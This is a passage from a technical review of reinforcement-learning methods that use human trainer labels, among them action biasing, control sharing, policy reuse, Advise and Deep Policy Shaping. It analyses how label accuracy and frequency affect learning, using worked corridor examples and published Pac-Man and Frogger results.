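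Their experiments do not test wrong heuristics. In Mountain Car, the heuristic was to push in whichever direction increased the car's speed, the same sound rule that Bignold and colleagues used for their simulated trainer. Over 30 training sessions of up to 500 episodes each, the best solution took an average of 115 steps with the heuristic and 430 with plain Q-learning.

*Enhancing Q-Learning with Large Language Model Heuristics* (2024) applies similar reasoning to advice from language models. It proves that adding this advice as a heuristic leaves the final Q-values unchanged, and it treats hallucinations as overestimates or underestimates of an action's value. In Q-learning generally, overestimates are easier to correct, because the agent takes an overestimated action and finds out that it is worse than expected, but may avoid an underestimated one for a long time.

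### Control sharing ignores the size of the loss

If the agent in the corridor instead uses control sharing, it follows the stored advice with probability B in cell 2, the only cell where the advice is wrong, and otherwise moves right. From cell 2, it either goes left and comes back or goes right twice and reaches the goal. Either way, the attempt takes two moves. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1 − B, so the agent needs 1 / (1 − B) attempts, or 2 / (1 − B) moves, on average.

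| B | Average moves from cell 2 to the goal | Average discounted return from cell 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5.13 |
| 0.9 | 20 | −3.36 |
| 0.99 | 200 | −9.09 |
| 1 | never arrives | −10 |

The harm rises steeply as B approaches 1. The size of the difference in value, here 3.42, does not affect how often the agent turns back. If the penalty for moving left from cell 2 were 100 instead of 1, an agent with the correct Q-values would still move left with probability B. Likewise, a control-sharing agent whose Q-values reflected the penalty of 500 for entering the water in Frogger would still jump in whenever the stored advice was to do so and the random draw favoured the advice.

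Control sharing also gives a single label more influence. With Griffith and colleagues' settings (B rises by 1 per label and falls by 0.001 per time step), one label gives the trainer full control of the agent in that state. If the trainer approves of moving left in cell 2 once and then stays silent, the agent turns back about 27 more times on average before it first makes its own choice.

A comparison with action biasing requires a label value scaled to the corridor's rewards. Griffith and colleagues used 100 in games where winning earns 500, which is equivalent to 2 in the corridor, where the goal earns 10. One mistaken approval then adds a bias of 2 towards moving left, less than the 3.42 needed to mislead an agent with correct Q-values. A second approval soon afterwards raises the bias to about 4 and misleads the agent for about 290 steps. With control sharing, two approvals would give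 the trainer full control for about 1,000 steps.

The timing of the fading matters too. In the 2010 version, Knox and Stone started the probability at 1 and reduced it by 2% after each episode. An episode in the corridor ends only at the goal, so an agent with the wrong advice would pace forever in its first episode and the probability would never fall. Their Mountain Car agents avoided this problem because the trainers' models could drive the car up the hill without help. Reducing the probability after every step would free the corridor agent from its loop.

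Griffith and colleagues note that even with B set to exactly the right level of trust, an agent using control sharing cannot combine its own knowledge with the trainer's advice. Suppose there are three actions. The agent has learned that the second is bad but cannot tell the first from the third, and the trainer has ruled out only the first. Together, the two sources identify the third action. With control sharing, the agent uses only one source at a time, so it always has to guess between two actions. Action biasing adds the two sources together, so the third action gets the highest total.

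Switching between two policies can also make the advice worse. Knox and Stone warn that control sharing can produce erratic behaviour, with many good and bad actions in a short time, which makes it harder for a trainer to give clear feedback. Experiments that simulate a trainer with a fixed error rate don't capture this effect.

### Advice from an old policy

Knox and Stone describe control sharing as equivalent to an earlier rule in which the advice comes from policies the agent has already learned for other goals. Fernández and Veloso used this rule in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse in a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2006) to help a simulated robot learn to reach a goal in an office building. At each step, the robot follows the old policy it is reusing with probability ψ. Otherwise it uses the policy it is learning, with some random exploration.

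Fernández and Veloso, though, faded the old policy's influence within each episode, setting ψ to 1 at the start and reducing it by 5% per step, so that it falls to about a half after 14 steps and a tenth after 45. The old policy therefore controls the beginning of each episode, and the robot makes more of its own choices towards the end. Because ψ returns to 1 in the next episode, an unsuitable policy keeps interfering throughout training.

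The building was a grid of 24 × 21 cells with several rooms. The robot received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Each episode lasted at most 100 steps. Fernández and Veloso measured the average discounted reward over 2,000 episodes and repeated each test ten times. With a discount factor of 0.95, an average of 0.2 corresponds to reaching the goal in about 31 steps in every episode.

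When the old goal was in the same room as the new one, the score passed 0.15 within 100 episodes and settled at around 0.2. With two old policies for very different goals, the score stayed below 0.05. Of the robots that learned from scratch, one that always took the action with the highest Q-value reached almost 0.1, and one that gradually reduced its random exploration did better. Each old policy was flawless for its own task, so its errors on the new task were systematic.

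These scores mainly measure reward lost during learning. The old policy made most of the early moves in every episode, including the last one, so a low score does not show that the robot itself learned a bad policy.

Fernández and Veloso's remedy was to let the robot choose, at the start of each episode, which policy to use. The robot keeps an average W_j of the reward it has earned with each policy j, old or new, and chooses policy j with probability proportional to e^(τW_j). The number τ starts at 0, so all policies are equally likely at first, and rises by 0.05 per episode. After 200 episodes, a policy with an average 0.1 higher than another's is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. After 2,000 episodes, it is about 22,000 times as likely.

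With a library of three unsuitable policies, the robot now did about as well as the robot that learned from scratch and always took the action that looked best. It had learned that the old policies were no use and stopped choosing them. This makes control sharing sensitive to reward again, but only at the level of whole policies. If a policy is excellent apart from one bad move, its average reward stays high and the robot keeps using it, including the bad move.

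Strong control over the agent's actions makes wrong advice dangerous, but it is useful if the old policy is reliably safe. *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2018) applied the same rule to helicopter hovering and a business management problem, and reported that the rule could avoid undesirable situations completely without making the final policy worse.

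### A label value that suits one accuracy fails at another

In action biasing, the designer has to decide how much reward a "right" label is worth. Griffith and colleagues chose 100 for both their games after tuning it with frequent, flawless labels, then tested whether other values would suit less accurate trainers. They tried 0 (the no-advice baseline), 500 and 1,000, with 500 runs of 300 episodes for each. They left control sharing out of this test because the label value doesn't affect it.

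In Pac-Man, a label value of 1,000 did better than the baseline when the trainer labelled half of the actions with 80% accuracy. When the trainer labelled every action with 55% accuracy, the same value did far worse than the baseline, and a value of 0 gave the best results. The exact value mattered less at 80% accuracy, where 100, 500 and 1,000 could all give good results in both games.

The scale of the rewards helps to explain the failure. Winning at Pac-Man gives a reward of 500 and losing gives −500, so the Q-values of two actions rarely differ by much more than 1,000. A single label worth 1,000 can therefore cancel almost any difference the agent has learned, and a few more labels make B · H larger than every such difference. Action biasing then no longer protects the agent from serious mistakes and behaves much like control sharing with B at 1.

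The influence weight makes this worse because it counts labels whether or not they agree. If a trainer labels the same action "right" eleven times and "wrong" nine times, the evidence is weak, but B still rises to about 20, as it would with twenty unanimous labels. The trainer with 55% accuracy also gave twice as many labels per action as the one with 80%, so B grew faster for the less accurate trainer. The experiment changed accuracy and frequency together, so some of the damage may come from the larger number of labels.

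Task size also matters. Griffith and colleagues built a larger Frogger on a 6 × 6 grid with 33,360 states and kept the same settings for the label value and B. With a trainer who labelled half of the actions with 80% accuracy, action biasing and control sharing now performed almost exactly like the baseline. The agent takes much longer to learn a task this large, so the labels' influence faded too early to be useful. The same fading would limit the harm from wrong labels.

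At 55% accuracy, the best label value was the one that made the agent ignore the trainer, although such labels still contain a little information. A designer would need to know the trainer's accuracy to choose a suitable value in advance, and neither formula includes it. Griffith and colleagues knew the exact accuracy of their simulated trainers, but they point out that they could not have worked out from it how to set r_h or how fast B should rise and fall.

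## Policy shaping: treating labels as uncertain evidence about the best action

Griffith and colleagues introduced policy shaping with an algorithm called Advise. Its only setting is the estimated consistency Ĉ, the accuracy the agent assumes its trainer has. The designer no longer has to choose a label value or decide how fast an influence weight should rise and fall. The agent uses Ĉ and the labels received so far to calculate how likely each action is to be the best one, then combines the result with its own experience. As in action biasing and control sharing, the labels influence only the choice of actions.

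Najar and Chetouani use "policy shaping" more broadly, for any method that applies advice to the agent's policy, including action biasing and control sharing. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise classes Advise as guidance that acts on the policy, separate from methods that add to the reward. Below, the term refers only to Advise and the algorithms built on it.

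### From labels to probabilities

Suppose the trainer has called an action "right" u times and "wrong" v times in the same state, and each label independently agrees with the truth with probability C. If the action is good, the probability of these labels is C^u (1−C)^v. If it is bad, every "right" is a mistake and every "wrong" is correct, so the probability is (1−C)^u C^v. An agent that considers both cases equally likely beforehand can apply Bayes' rule, which divides the probability of the labels in the first case by the total for both. Most of the terms cancel, and only the difference Δ = u − v remains:

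P(good) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1−C)^Δ)

Each "right" label multiplies the odds that the action is good by C/(1−C), and each "wrong" label divides them by the same number. At C = 0.8 this number is 4, so one "right" label gives a probability of 0.8 that the action is good, two give 0.94 and three give 0.98. One "wrong" label gives 0.2, and a "right" and a "wrong" together bring the probability back to 0.5.

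This formula judges every action separately, so several actions in a state can be good. In their experiments, Griffith and colleagues used another version, which assumes that each state has exactly one best action and that the trainer has this action in mind. Approval of one action then counts against all the others. The weight of action a is

C^Δ(a) × (1−C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions)

and the agent divides each weight by their total to get probabilities. Only the ratios between the weights matter, so the agent can also use [C/(1−C)]^Δ(a), a shorter form that appears in Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez's *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

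The choice of version affects how much a single label influences the agent. At C = 0.8, the one-best-action version makes an approved action four times as likely as one without labels. In the version that judges actions separately, the approved action has a probability of 0.8 and the unlabelled one stays at 0.5, a ratio of 1.6. The stronger assumption that only one action is best therefore gives every label more influence, including the wrong ones.

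### Combining the labels with the agent's own policy

The agent multiplies the probabilities from the labels, π_F, by those from its own learning, π_R:

π(a) ∝ π_R(a) × π_F(a)

For this to work, π_R has to reflect how sure the agent is. Griffith and colleagues used Bayesian Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a probability distribution for each Q-value instead of a single estimate. The agent repeatedly draws a value for every action from these distributions and counts how often each action has the highest value.

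Multiplication lets the agent use both sources at once, which control sharing cannot do. The agent in the earlier example has learned that the second of three actions is bad but rates the first and third equally. Its own probabilities might be 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. If the trainer disapproves of the first action and Ĉ is 0.8, that action's weight falls to a quarter of its previous value, and the probabilities become 0.19, 0.03 and 0.77.

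The product correctly combines two sources that are independent given the best action. Erskine and colleagues also divide by each action's prior probability of being best, since otherwise the agent would count that prior twice. This division changes nothing when all actions start out equally likely.

### Why inaccurate labels count for less

Evidence adds up on a logarithmic scale. A correct label moves the logarithm of the odds by ln(C/(1−C)) towards the truth, and a wrong one moves it equally far in the other direction. A proportion C of the labels is correct and 1 − C is wrong, so the average evidence per label is

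(2C − 1) × ln(C/(1−C))

| Consistency C | Factor by which one label changes the odds | Average evidence per label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 1.22 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 0.34 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1.76 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.50 |

On average, a label at C = 0.55 carries about 41 times less evidence than one at C = 0.8. Part of the drop occurs because correct labels outnumber wrong ones by only 10 in every 100, instead of 60. The rest occurs because the agent changes its odds by a factor of 1.22 per label, instead of 4. An agent that gave labels a fixed value would not adjust for their accuracy in this way.

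Weak labels can still be useful in large numbers. At C = 0.55 a single label is wrong 45% of the time, but the majority of 101 independent labels on the same action is wrong only about 16% of the time. If 56 of the 101 labels favour an action, the odds that it is good are about 9 to 1, but if only 51 do, they are 1.2 to 1. The influence weight in action biasing does not depend on the size of the majority. Advise does take it into account, so at C = 0.55, eleven "right" and nine "wrong" labels give a probability of only 0.60 that the action is good.

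### One wrong approval in the corridor

Suppose the agent in cell 2 has learned to move right with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1, and the trainer then mistakenly approves of moving left. In the one-best-action version, the agent multiplies the weight of moving left by Ĉ/(1−Ĉ). At Ĉ = 0.8, that weight becomes 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, while the weight of moving right stays at 0.9. The probability of moving left therefore rises from 0.1 to 0.4 / 1.3 = 0.31.

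| Ĉ | Chance of moving left in cell 2 | Average moves from cell 2 to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 2.2 |
| 0.55 | 0.12 | 2.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 2.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 24 |

(The last column assumes that the agent always moves right in the other cells and learns nothing new on the way.)

At Ĉ = 0.5 the agent ignores the label, and at 0.8 the mistake adds less than one move. At 0.99 one label is enough to overturn what the agent has learned. The label's weight is fixed, but the agent's own evidence can grow. Once the agent favours moving right by 0.99 to 0.01, its chance of turning back is 0.04 at Ĉ = 0.8, but still 0.5 at Ĉ = 0.99. Advise therefore doesn't need a schedule for fading out the labels if Ĉ is reasonable and the agent's confidence keeps rising.

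### When Ĉ is too high or too low

Nobody knows C exactly when the trainer is a person. Griffith and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong estimate in their two small games, with a simulated trainer who labelled half of the actions with 80% accuracy. They set the estimate Ĉ to 1.0, 0.8 or 0.55 and averaged 500 runs of 300 episodes for each value.

With Ĉ at 0.55, the agent underestimated the trainer's accuracy and would have needed about seven labels to be as sure as it should have been after one. It therefore gained little from good labels, but it still learned about as fast as the no-advice baseline.

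Overestimating the trainer's accuracy made the agent learn faster in both games. This is surprising because at Ĉ = 1 a single label has infinite weight and the agent takes the action with the highest Δ. The result may be due to how often this trainer gave labels. After a mistaken approval, the agent repeats the action, which gives the trainer more chances to disapprove of it. At C = 0.8, it takes 1.7 more labels on average to cancel the mistaken one, or about 3.3 visits if the trainer labels half of them. At C = 0.55, it takes ten labels. If a trainer with 80% accuracy labels only one action in a hundred, the agent repeats the mistake about 170 times on average before the labels cancel out.

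Griffith and colleagues therefore warn that too high an estimate of C can lead to a suboptimal policy, especially when labels are very infrequent. The full version of their paper recommends the closest overestimate of C, which a reviewer had suggested, while the shorter conference version recommends a value as close to C as possible. The experiment covered only one combination of accuracy and frequency, so it gives little support for overestimating C in general.

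Overconfidence does the most damage when the labels are close to random. Suppose C is 0.5 but the agent assumes it is 0.8. After 100 labels on one action, chance alone puts Δ about 8 away from zero on average. The agent then believes that the action is good, or that it is bad, at odds of 4⁸ to 1 (about 65,000 to 1). People's labels in the Mountain Car trial by Bignold and colleagues were about this inaccurate.

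A trainer with 80% accuracy would almost never give the same action eleven "right" labels and nine "wrong" ones, so a split like this suggests that Ĉ is too high. Advise misses this evidence because it uses only the difference between the two counts. An agent that assumes 80% accuracy therefore gives the action a 0.94 probability of being good, the same as it would after two "right" labels and no "wrong" ones.

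### Trainers who are wrong more often than right

If C is 0.2 and the agent knows it, the labels are as useful as at C = 0.8, with the same average evidence per label of 0.83. The factor C/(1−C) is then 1/4, so the agent treats approval as evidence against an action and disapproval as evidence for it.

If the agent assumes 0.8 instead, the same labels make it increasingly confident in bad actions. Ten labels on a bad action include on average eight approvals and two disapprovals. Δ is then 6, and the agent multiplies the odds in favour of the bad action by 4⁶, or 4,096. Ten more labels with the same split multiply the odds by 4,096 again. More labels would eventually correct the agent's estimates if it had overestimated a trainer who was mostly correct, but here they make the estimates worse.

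*Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) tested fixed and learned estimates of trainer accuracy, Ĉ, in Pac-Man on a 5 × 5 grid. Simulated trainers with true accuracies from 0.2 to 0.9 labelled 20% of the actions, and each result was an average over 200 runs of 2,000 episodes. Fixing Ĉ at 0.8 severely reduced the agent's total reward when the trainer's true accuracy was different. When the agent instead estimated each trainer's accuracy as it learned, trainers whose accuracies were equally far from 0.5, such as 0.2 and 0.8, helped it about equally.

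### The same mistake in the same state

An agent can have the right value of Ĉ and still go wrong. Suppose the trainer is 80% accurate across the task but always approves of moving left in cell 2. The agent, which favours moving right by 0.9 to 0.1, treats each approval as new, independent evidence for moving left.

| Approvals of moving left | Chance of moving left at Ĉ = 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
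| 1 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.99 |

The formula assumes that the trainer's errors are independent, so the agent counts five approvals that stem from one misconception as five separate pieces of evidence, although they provide no more evidence than one. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) acknowledge in a footnote to *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* that this assumption is an approximation, since a person who misjudges an action in some state once may be more likely to misjudge it there again. They set Ĉ to 0.7 when they tested the algorithm with 26 human trainers. A cautious value like this slows the build-up of confidence from repeated errors but does not stop it. Even at Ĉ = 0.55, eleven approvals are enough to make the agent in the corridor prefer moving left.

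The version of Advise that Cederborg and colleagues used, which judges actions separately, limits the damage from mistaken approvals. Approval can raise an action's probability from 0.5 to at most 1, so it can at most double the action's weight. In cell 2, this keeps the chance of moving left at or below 0.18, however often the trainer approves of it. Mistaken disapproval has no such limit because it can push an action's weight to zero. After three disapprovals of moving right at Ĉ = 0.8, the agent moves left with probability 0.78.

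### What the reviewers objected to

In the published NeurIPS reviews of the 2013 paper, one reviewer disputed the claim that Advise does not convert labels into values, since Δ is itself a number computed from the labels. Griffith and colleagues replied that they use Δ only to estimate how likely an action is to be the right one, and never combine it with the values inside the learning algorithm.

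The reviewer's point is stronger for some later versions of Advise. The agent in the experiments of Yamagata and colleagues uses Boltzmann exploration, which means that it chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/τ). The number τ, called the temperature, sets how random the choice is. Multiplying this probability by [Ĉ/(1−Ĉ)]^Δ has the same effect as adding

τ × Δ × ln(Ĉ/(1−Ĉ))

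to the Q-value. Advise is then a form of action biasing in which each label is worth τ × ln(Ĉ/(1−Ĉ)), or 2.08 with their temperature of 1.5 and Ĉ at 0.8. The only other difference is that the agent does not always take the action with the highest total, but chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(total/τ).

In the corridor, an agent with correct Q-values and this temperature moves right with probability 0.91. Two mistaken approvals add 4.16 to the value of moving left, more than the difference of 3.42 between the two Q-values, and from then on the agent turns back more often than not. More training does not help, because the Q-values are already correct and the temperature stays the same. In Pac-Man, it would take about 240 mistaken approvals to outweigh a Q-value difference of 500. Action biasing provides the same protection against serious mistakes. Advise adds a label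 value that follows from the trainer's assumed accuracy, and a count in which contradictory labels cancel.

Another reviewer worried that people are inconsistent in systematic ways. For example, a trainer teaching a rat to pull a chain first rewards it for approaching the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. Griffith and colleagues replied that such labels would guide the agent's exploration towards the right part of the task while it learned Q-values from the environment's reward, and that the Q-values should produce the proper behaviour once the labels had tapered off. This is plausible for the rat, because approaching the chain is a useful step. It is less convincing when the trainer is simply mistaken about the task, because Advise keeps its label counts after the trainer stops giving labels, and the agent's own evidence has to outweigh them.

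The same reviewer thought it was too strong to assume that a person knows only one best action per state, and asked what would happen if a trainer wavered between two. Griffith and colleagues pointed to the version without this assumption. They said that even with it, both actions would eventually become more likely than the bad ones, but more slowly. They expected people to choose one good action far more often than the others.

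Their reply covers a trainer who approves of both actions, but not one who rejects a good alternative. Cederborg and colleagues built a simulated trainer from a single policy that always won at Pac-Man. It labelled every departure from this policy "wrong", including moves that would also have won, so it repeated the same mistakes in the same states. Its labels still helped the agent, partly because the trainer was correct in the most dangerous states, where only one move escapes the ghost.

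A third reviewer objected that multiplication gives both sources equal weight even if one is less reliable. Griffith and colleagues answered that the probabilities already express reliability. When Ĉ is near 0.5, the labels do not favour any action, and the agent follows its own policy. This answer holds only if the probabilities from both sources accurately reflect their uncertainty. They note in the paper that Bayesian Q-learning becomes certain too quickly, and they had to tune an extra exploration setting by hand to compensate.

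### Deep Policy Shaping

Advise counts labels separately for every state and action. In a task with continuous states, such as the angles of a robot arm, the agent hardly ever returns to exactly the same state, so the counts for its current state would almost always be zero. *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces (Student Abstract)* (Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, 2021) replaces the counts with a neural network that takes the state as input and estimates the probability that each action is good. The agent then multiplies these estimates by its own action probabilities, as in Advise.

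The trainer's accuracy enters through the loss, the number that training tries to minimise. If the trainer calls an action "right", the probability of this label according to the network is

y C + (1 − y)(1 − C)

The first term covers a good action with a correct label, and the second covers a bad action with an incorrect label. For a "wrong" label, C and 1 − C swap. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability.

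Suppose the network estimates a 1% chance that an action is good (y = 0.01), and the trainer approves of the action. If C is 1, the loss is 4.6, and it grows without limit as y approaches zero. If C is 0.8, the loss is 1.58 and can never exceed 1.61, so training pushes the network less strongly to agree with every label. If C is 0.5, the loss is 0.69 whatever the value of y, so the network learns nothing from the labels.

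However, training with this loss can still produce more confident estimates than Advise does. After a single approval at C = 0.8, Advise gives a probability of 0.8, but the loss is lowest when y is 1, so a flexible enough network could become certain from one label. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz's longer *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces* acknowledges that the network may still fit the noise in the labels. The algorithm averages several estimates to measure uncertainty better, and it confines the output to a range around 0.5 that narrows over time. Once the range has shrunk to between 0.25 and 0.75, the labels can favour one action over another by at most 3 to 1. This narrowing, which Advise lacks, also limits how long a systematic mistake can mislead the agent.

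Wei and colleagues tested Deep Policy Shaping on a simulated arm with two joints. The agent could turn either joint in either direction or do nothing, and earned a reward of 1 whenever the tip of the arm was within 0.015 of a target. A previously trained network supplied labels for the first 10,000 time steps. They flipped none, 25% or 40% of the labels and gave the agent the exact accuracy. They compared the algorithm with the same learner without advice and with DQN-TAMER, which has no setting for accuracy and is a neural-network version of a method Knox and Stone tested in 2010. The table gives the change in cumulative reward relative to the no-advice baseline.

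| Labels correct | Deep Policy Shaping, average of 100 random settings | DQN-TAMER, average of 100 random settings | Deep Policy Shaping, best of 10 settings | DQN-TAMER, best of 10 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +16% | +5% | +35% | +25% |
| 75% | +4% | +1% | +15% | +1% |
| 60% | −2% | −6% | +6% | +11% |

The settings include how fast the network learns and how fast the labels lose influence. The averages over random settings are more relevant to a person training a robot, who can seldom repeat the training to find good settings. On this measure, the benefit of Deep Policy Shaping shrank as accuracy fell, and at 60% accuracy its 2% difference from the baseline was not statistically significant. DQN-TAMER was significantly worse than the baseline at that accuracy. With the best settings, DQN-TAMER did better than Deep Policy Shaping at 60%, but that difference was not significant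 either.

Wei and colleagues left the effect of a wrong value of C to future work. They also flipped labels uniformly across all states and actions, so the trainer made no systematic mistakes. Systematic mistakes could do more harm in their method than in Advise, because a network applies what it learns from one state to similar ones, including states the trainer never labeled.

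## The four methods compared at different error rates

When Griffith and colleagues introduced Advise in 2013, they tested all four methods with the same two games, simulated trainer and underlying learner. Their experiment is still the most direct evidence on how the methods rank when a trainer gives wrong labels.

### The games, the trainers and the settings

The Pac-Man agent moves through a 5 × 5 grid with walls, two food pellets and one ghost. It earns 10 points for each pellet and 500 for clearing the grid, and loses 500 if the ghost catches it and 1 per time step. A well-played game scores a little over 500. The Frogger agent must cross a 4 × 4 grid with two moving cars and two water hazards. It earns 500 points for getting across, and loses 500 if it jumps into the water or a car hits it and 1 per time step. A single bad move can kill the agent in either game. Pac-Man has four actions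 and Frogger has five, because the frog can also stay still.

The learner was Bayesian Q-learning, which also served as the no-advice baseline. Each run lasted 300 episodes, and Griffith and colleagues averaged 500 runs.

The trainer used the hand-marked best actions and had four settings. In the best setting, it labelled every action correctly (L = 1, C = 1). In the other three, it labelled every action with 55% accuracy, one action in ten with perfect accuracy, or half the actions with 80% accuracy.

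Advise received the true value of C. For the other methods, as before, B rose by 1 with each label and fell by 0.001 on other time steps. The label value was 100, except for reward shaping in Frogger, where it was 1.

| Trainer | Game | Reward shaping | Action biasing | Control sharing | Advise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1, C = 1 | Pac-Man | 0.54 ± 0.02 | 0.58 ± 0.02 | 0.34 ± 0.03 | 0.77 ± 0.02 |
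| L = 1, C = 1 | Frogger | 0.11 ± 0.07 | 0.16 ± 0.05 | 0.07 ± 0.06 | 0.45 ± 0.04 |
| L = 0.5, C = 0.8 | Pac-Man | 0.17 ± 0.12 | 0.25 ± 0.04 | −0.18 ± 0.19 | 0.13 ± 0.08 |
| L = 0.5, C = 0.8 | Frogger | 0.05 ± 0.07 | 0.09 ± 0.06 | 0.01 ± 0.07 | 0.22 ± 0.06 |
| L = 1, C = 0.55 | Pac-Man | −0.47 ± 0.30 | −0.33 ± 0.17 | −2.87 ± 0.12 | −0.01 ± 0.11 |
| L = 1, C = 0.55 | Frogger | 0 ± 0.08 | 0.05 ± 0.06 | −0.32 ± 0.13 | 0.02 ± 0.07 |
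| L = 0.1, C = 1 | Pac-Man | 0.14 ± 0.04 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.01 ± 0.12 | 0.21 ± 0.05 |
| L = 0.1, C = 1 | Frogger | 0.03 ± 0.07 | 0.04 ± 0.06 | 0.02 ± 0.07 | 0.16 ± 0.06 |

A score of 0 means that the agent collected as much reward over the 300 episodes as the baseline. Griffith and colleagues describe the scores as a percentage of the maximum possible reward "with respect to" the baseline. This most plausibly means that a score of 1 is the maximum, so one unit is the difference between the baseline and the maximum. If the baseline averaged 250 points per game of Pac-Man, for example, that difference would be about 260 points, and a score of −2.87 would mean an average of about −496, which an agent gets by losing almost every game. On this reading, the unit differs between the games, so −2.87 in Pac-Man and −0.32 in Frogger do not show that control sharing lost nine times as many points in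 Pac-Man.

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations. In Frogger with 55% accurate advice, the scores of reward shaping, action biasing and Advise differ by less than one standard deviation. These differences may still be real, because an average over 500 runs is much more precise than a single run. But someone who trains an agent once could easily see the opposite order.

### What happened as accuracy fell

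Two of the trainers labelled every action and differed only in accuracy, so comparing them best isolates the effect of accuracy. When accuracy fell from 100% to 55% in Pac-Man, reward shaping, action biasing and control sharing went from clearly above the baseline to clearly below it. Advise went from the largest gain to almost exactly the baseline.

In Frogger, Advise's score fell further than any other method's, from 0.45 to 0.02, but it had started highest and still finished no worse than the baseline. Control sharing's score fell slightly less, from 0.07 to −0.32, but it ended well below the baseline. The size of the drop is therefore a poor measure of how well a method tolerates inaccurate advice.

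Advise also lost much of its benefit at the intermediate setting, where half of the actions were labelled at 80% accuracy. Its score was about a sixth of its best in Pac-Man and about half in Frogger. In Pac-Man it did worse than both action biasing and reward shaping. Griffith and colleagues explain that action biasing gave the labels more influence than they deserved, but that this trainer corrected itself often enough for the extra influence to help the agent towards the goal without causing loops. This fits their finding that Advise itself learned faster with this trainer when it overestimated C, the accuracy of the labels, than when it used the true value.

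The trainer who labels rarely but is always right produces the same surplus of correct labels over wrong ones as the trainer who labels often but is right 55% of the time. In Pac-Man, every method did better with the rare, flawless labels. In Frogger, action biasing and reward shaping each performed similarly with both trainers, while Advise scored 0.16 with the flawless labels and 0.02 with the frequent ones. Advise can make full use of a label when it is given a trainer accuracy of 100%.

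### A misprint in the published table

The original table has a misprint that reverses its main result. It gives L = 0.1 and C = 1 under the heading "Reduced Consistency", and L = 1 and C = 0.55 under "Reduced Frequency". The text and figure captions give these values the other way round, as the headings require. The shorter conference version by Griffith and colleagues has the same misprint. Anyone relying on the printed values will wrongly conclude that rare, flawless labels ruin control sharing and that labels with 55% accuracy help all four methods.

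The headings could be wrong and the printed values correct for the scores below them, but this seems unlikely. Griffith and colleagues discuss how inconsistent labels blocked learning, and they refer to the third column of scores, which contains the −2.87, as the most extreme example. If the printed values were correct, it would also be hard to explain how an agent could lose so much by following labels that are never wrong.

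The misprint may have occurred when the authors moved the table's headings and scores but left the values of L and C where they were. In the published reviews, a reviewer of the paper by Griffith and colleagues noted that the table and the figures listed the trainers in different orders, and apparently saw the infrequent trainer in second place in the table. In the final version, the heading for reduced consistency is in second place.

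### Why control sharing collapsed

Griffith and colleagues attribute control sharing's worst results to B, which overestimated how much information the labels contained. This could happen because, with L = 1, B for an action rises every time the agent takes it. In states that the agent visits often, the trainer's labels therefore keep full or almost full control, whatever the agent has learned.

A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how badly such an agent would play. Suppose B stays at 1 or above for every action in a state, and each new label replaces the previous one for that action. The agent then repeats an approved action until the trainer calls it "wrong". Once the trainer has called every action "wrong", the agent picks one at random. If there are k actions and only one is best, the agent chooses the best one in the long run with probability

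C / [C + (k − 1)(1 − C)]

| Consistency C | Best action chosen in Pac-Man (k = 4) | Best action chosen in Frogger (k = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 20% |
| 0.55 | 29% | 23% |
| 0.8 | 57% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

With control sharing, the agent plays almost at random when the advice is 55% accurate. More training does not help, because as long as the trainer keeps labelling, the agent does not use what it has learned. Even at 80% accuracy, it would choose the best action in Pac-Man only 57% of the time, which fits its score of −0.18 there.

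The formula gives the same probability that the one-best-action version of Advise assigns to an action after a single approval. Advise also uses further labels and the agent's own experience, while the control-sharing agent in this calculation is limited to the evidence of one label.

Action biasing used the same schedule for B but hurt performance much less, probably because one mistaken approval worth 100 cannot outweigh an expected loss of 500. Repeated mistaken approvals can outweigh it, which may explain why action biasing still finished below the baseline in Pac-Man.

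The schedule for B also makes the agent stop using good advice. After one correct approval, the trainer's influence on that choice falls to a half after 500 time steps and to zero after 1,000. This decay probably contributed to control sharing's scores of only 0.01 and 0.02 when labels were rare but always correct.

It is harder to say how long the damage lasts, because Griffith and colleagues published learning curves for only four of the eight combinations of game and trainer, and Pac-Man at 55% accuracy is not one of them. The calculation suggests that the agent would not recover until the trainer stopped labelling. It could then recover quickly if its Q-values were sound.

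### The larger Frogger

The enlarged Frogger had four cars and 33,360 states, too many to label by hand. To build a trainer, Griffith and colleagues ran Bayesian Q-learning 500 times, for 50,000 episodes each, and treated the highest-valued action in each state as correct. The trainer labelled half of the agent's actions, with 80% accuracy. The results are averages over 160 runs of 50,000 episodes.

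Reward shaping had almost no effect there, like action biasing and control sharing, whereas Advise still learned faster than the baseline.

The schedule for B is poorly suited to a game of this size. If the agent visited all 33,360 states equally often, it would return to a given state about once every 33,360 steps, so a label would usually expire long before the agent could use it. Real visits are less even, and states near the start come up much more often, but many labels would still expire unused. Advise keeps its label counts indefinitely, so a label can help whenever the agent returns to that state.

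Griffith and colleagues conclude that a designer has to retune how fast B rises and falls for every new task, whereas Ĉ depends only on the trainer. This is a practical advantage for Advise, but they tested only 80% accuracy in this experiment, so it does not show how the methods handle less accurate labels in a large task.

### How fair the comparison was

The experimenters gave Advise the true accuracy of each trainer. They tuned the other three methods with the flawless trainer and kept those settings for the other trainers. In the comparison at 55% accuracy, Advise therefore had the right setting, while the other methods had settings tuned for flawless advice.

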